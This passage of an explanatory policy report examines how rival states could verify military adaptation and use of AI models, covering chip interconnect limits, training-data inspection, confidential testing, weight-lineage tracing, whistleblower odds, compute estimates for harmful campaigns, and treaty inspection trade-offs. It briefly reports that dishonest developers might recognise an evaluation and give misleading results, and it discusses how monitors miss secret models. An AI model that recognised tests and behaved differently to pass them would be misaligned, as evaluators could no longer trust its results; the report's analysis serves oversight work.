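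Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. That connection would be fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. The idea is practical because it needs only minor changes to existing technology. But 128 H100s could do in four days what the PLA laboratory's sixteen could do in a month, so a single group would be enough for many small adaptations.

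### Finding out what a model is for

Rahman and Tajdari's monitor does not read the training data or the weights. They present this as an advantage, since companies and governments are more likely to accept a monitor that can't expose their secrets. But it also means the monitor can't reveal what a model is for. Other kinds of evidence could reveal this, but collecting them requires much more access.

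| Evidence | Access needed | Would a rival government have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | The data, and proof that the developer trained on it | Only by agreement or espionage |
| Tests of the finished model | The ability to question the right model | Yes for a public model, but not for a secret one |
| Tracing a model to its base | The weights or, for some methods, the tokens the model considers most likely | Yes for a published model; otherwise it would need a stolen or captured copy |
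| Logs of a hosted model | The developer's records of customers, training files and requests | No, unless the developer shares them or spies obtain them |
| Interviews | Staff who know about the project | Only by agreement |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who are willing to report it | Only if one comes forward |

Fine-tuning data is usually the most direct evidence of a model's intended use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors log and review training data to check that it complies with agreed limits, possibly including limits on subject matter. Nobody has tested such a scheme between rival states. It would apply only to monitored chips, and the paper acknowledges that violators might have small, secret data centres.

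A check that allowed for even a small amount of missing data could overlook a military adaptation. Baker and colleagues say their methods could verify a rule covering 90% of an advanced model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it. ChatBIT's training dialogues came to an estimated 0.0025% of the text used to train Llama 2. Inspectors would also have to agree on what counts as military data, since a manual on treating gunshot wounds might come from an army or a city hospital.

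Testing the finished model avoids the need to see its data. Scher and Thiergart write that for a test to be useful, the tester must have the real model, neither side should learn the other's secrets, and the test must measure what it is meant to measure. Confidential computing, a feature of recent NVIDIA chips, could let a developer and an evaluator run an agreed test without the developer revealing the model or the evaluator revealing the questions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that this would be secure against every state. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of testing is still immature. Baker and colleagues warn that testing public products would miss non-public models, and that dishonest developers might recognise a test and give misleading results.

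Even a perfect test would measure a model's abilities, which may not reveal its intended use. EdgeRunner's military model and GPT-5 often scored so closely on military questions that their scores would not show which was built for soldiers. A more specialised test would sometimes help, for example by showing that a model recognised one country's missile launchers far better than other vehicles. Researchers can also study a model's internal workings, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current techniques inadequate for verifying those workings to outsiders.

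An investigator who has a model's weights can often find out which base model they came from, even if the developer doesn't state it. More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, document no parent model, according to *modelDNA* (2026). The paper describes a tool for inferring the parent from a sample of the weights. It reads 100–300 megabytes instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes of a typical seven-billion-weight model.

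Fine-tuning usually leaves enough of the original structure in the weights to show that two models are related. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) developed a score that measures how similar this structure is in two models. On their benchmarks, it ranked every fine-tuned or otherwise altered descendant above every unrelated model. They tested it mainly on GPT-2, a small, old language model, and on an even simpler type of network. They also tried it on ten public models in the Llama 2 format, and it correctly identified three as related and seven as unrelated.

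Distilled models are harder to trace this way because they don't inherit the teacher's weights. Thakur and Khoury's score correctly treats student and teacher as separate in ancestry, so it would not reveal that a military model had learned from a commercial one. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, compare the tokens to which models assign the highest probability. They tested five models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, a family that probably includes the DeepSeek-70B the PLA laboratory wanted. For each one, their method ranked the base model that had supplied its starting weights first or second among the candidates. The method is less reliable as evidence of descent, because models trained separately on the same data scored as more alike than fine-tuned versions of a shared base model.

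Tracing ChatBIT's origins would lead to Llama, but so would tracing those of thousands of harmless models. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to capture differences in post-training as well as shared descent, which comes closer to showing how a model was adapted. An investigator would still have to work out what those differences did. Tracing would be more useful after a model has been put to military use, for example to show whose model was running in a captured drone and whether its user had broken a licence.

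People who worked on the project can explain its purpose. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews, both long used in other fields, to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. They doubt that either method would be reliable for small-scale use of an advanced model, which needs only a few people.

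The number of people matters a great deal. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The probability that at least one person does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of people who know. For a project with 500 people, that is about 99%. For a team of six, the number of researchers who wrote the ChatBIT paper, it is about 6%. In practice, colleagues influence one another, and a military laboratory can choose people it trusts. But fitting a model to a weapon requires engineers, testers and operators as well as the people who train it. A model that selects targets is therefore more likely to have a whistleblower than one that answers questions about doctrine, even if both took the same afternoon to fine-tune.

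### Finding out how people use a model

A model can find trucks in a satellite picture for a relief agency in one request and for an air force in the next, with the same weights and the same amount of computing. A rule about how developers make models can't settle whether such a use is acceptable, because that depends on who is asking and what they do with the answer.

The amount of computing may even be a misleading guide to harm. In the position paper *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, estimated how much computing it would take to run harmful campaigns with models of fewer than 30 billion weights. The campaigns included disinformation, sexual extortion, email scams and voice-cloning fraud, and Puri based their scale on real cases, such as automated social media accounts during the Brexit campaign. Puri divided each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio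 and measured the computing for each piece on a V100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip several generations old. Puri then varied uncertain details, such as message length or model size, to get a range for each campaign. Ten V100s would be enough for even the highest estimates.

Puri compared these results with ordinary business and academic work, including recognising objects for self-driving vehicles, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls, detecting spam and training a recommendation system. Each of these tasks needed more computing than any of the simulated campaigns. The protein example used enough to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A limit on computing low enough to prevent the campaigns would therefore block a lot of legitimate work.

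The study measured civilian crimes and influence campaigns rather than military operations, and a different choice of ordinary tasks might have produced some overlap. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that such small models could carry out the campaigns successfully. But small models are improving quickly. Using benchmark data on more than 5,000 open models, Puri found that the model size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year, although developers may have tuned some models to do well on the benchmarks.

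The result probably carries over to military office work, which is mostly reading and writing text. It is less likely to hold for drone swarms and mass surveillance, which Puri says become more dangerous with more computing. Heavy daily use by a large army might also attract attention, but observers would still have to find out whether soldiers or ordinary customers were using the chips.

The developer of a hosted model can more easily find out how it is used, because its logs can record the sender, the request and the model's answer. Puri notes that OpenAI closed several accounts that had used its models for cyberattacks. This shows that a developer can discover harmful use, but not how many such accounts OpenAI missed or whether its staff can tell a soldier's innocent-looking question from a student's. Puri adds that these closures make offline models more attractive to attackers, because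 no company can watch what people do with them.

A rival government can't rely on these logs. If OpenAI or DeepSeek builds a system for its own country's armed forces, it will usually know the purpose but has little reason to tell a foreign government, and may be legally forbidden to. Even the developer may see very little of what happens on classified networks, as in the Pentagon's plan to train models on secret data.

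AI-enabled weapons are the hardest case. Harack and colleagues rate states' ability to verify detailed rules on them as very limited today, and expect it to remain limited after five years of serious effort. Many of these weapons are mobile, and their owners have strong reasons to keep inspectors away. They also see a related problem when one state gives another AI chips or knowledge, because the recipient can't easily prove that it will never use them against the sender. Harack and colleagues expect this risk to remain the main limit on such sharing agreements, however verification technology develops.

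The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists military use among the things states might want to verify. The most advanced hardware it describes could confirm any property of a computation without revealing anything else about it. But the hardware could not show whether an answer goes to a hospital or an army headquarters, because the destination is not a property of the computation. Inspectors would also need a way to confirm who the user was.

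### What a rival would have to reveal

States could allow more access, but they might lose more from it than they gained. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year as part of a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were valuable because seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also be used for spying. The two sides couldn't agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the case to explain why better technology may not lead to an agreement on AI.

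Daley considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size. To verify these declarations, inspectors might ask for records of the chips, their connections and the work they do. The same records could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. This risk comes from high integration, since one cluster of chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. The other side could also keep the records and analyse them years later with more powerful AI.

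Daley argues that these fears reinforce one another. A state that fears spying will restrict what inspectors can see. The other side is then less certain that its rival is complying, and the treaty's opponents there use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which make the fear of spying worse. Better monitoring can make agreement harder, because tools that extract more evidence of compliance from a set of records can also extract more secrets.

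Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability", which means designing monitors that provide evidence of compliance and as little else as possible. The inspected state could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this would work for large-scale computing against a hostile state. States would also need to test the technology together before they negotiated. Scientists did this for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

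A purpose shift is harder to filter than the large runs in Daley's example. To check the size of a run, inspectors need a number, which a secure device might be able to provide without revealing what the model learned. To check its purpose, they need to know what the data is about or what the model does, and in a military project that information is secret. The jointly trusted data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could examine the data privately and report only whether it broke an agreed rule. That would protect the details, but a report that a certain model was military would still reveal something an army might want to hide. States might accept this in a treaty that banned certain models, but they have much less reason to accept it if military models are legal and the other side simply wants to know about them.

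Daley's proposal also assumes that both countries value early warning. A country that expected a permanent advantage from being first would have little reason to give its rival early warning.

Inspectors may also discover a prohibited run too late. If the developer has already trained and copied the model, Daley writes, the treaty "provides information, not a warning". Daley recommends continuous monitoring, a fast process for challenging suspicious activity, and consequences that increase with the seriousness of the violation. A fine-tuning run as short as ChatBIT's leaves no time for such a challenge, whereas a large training run often lasts months.
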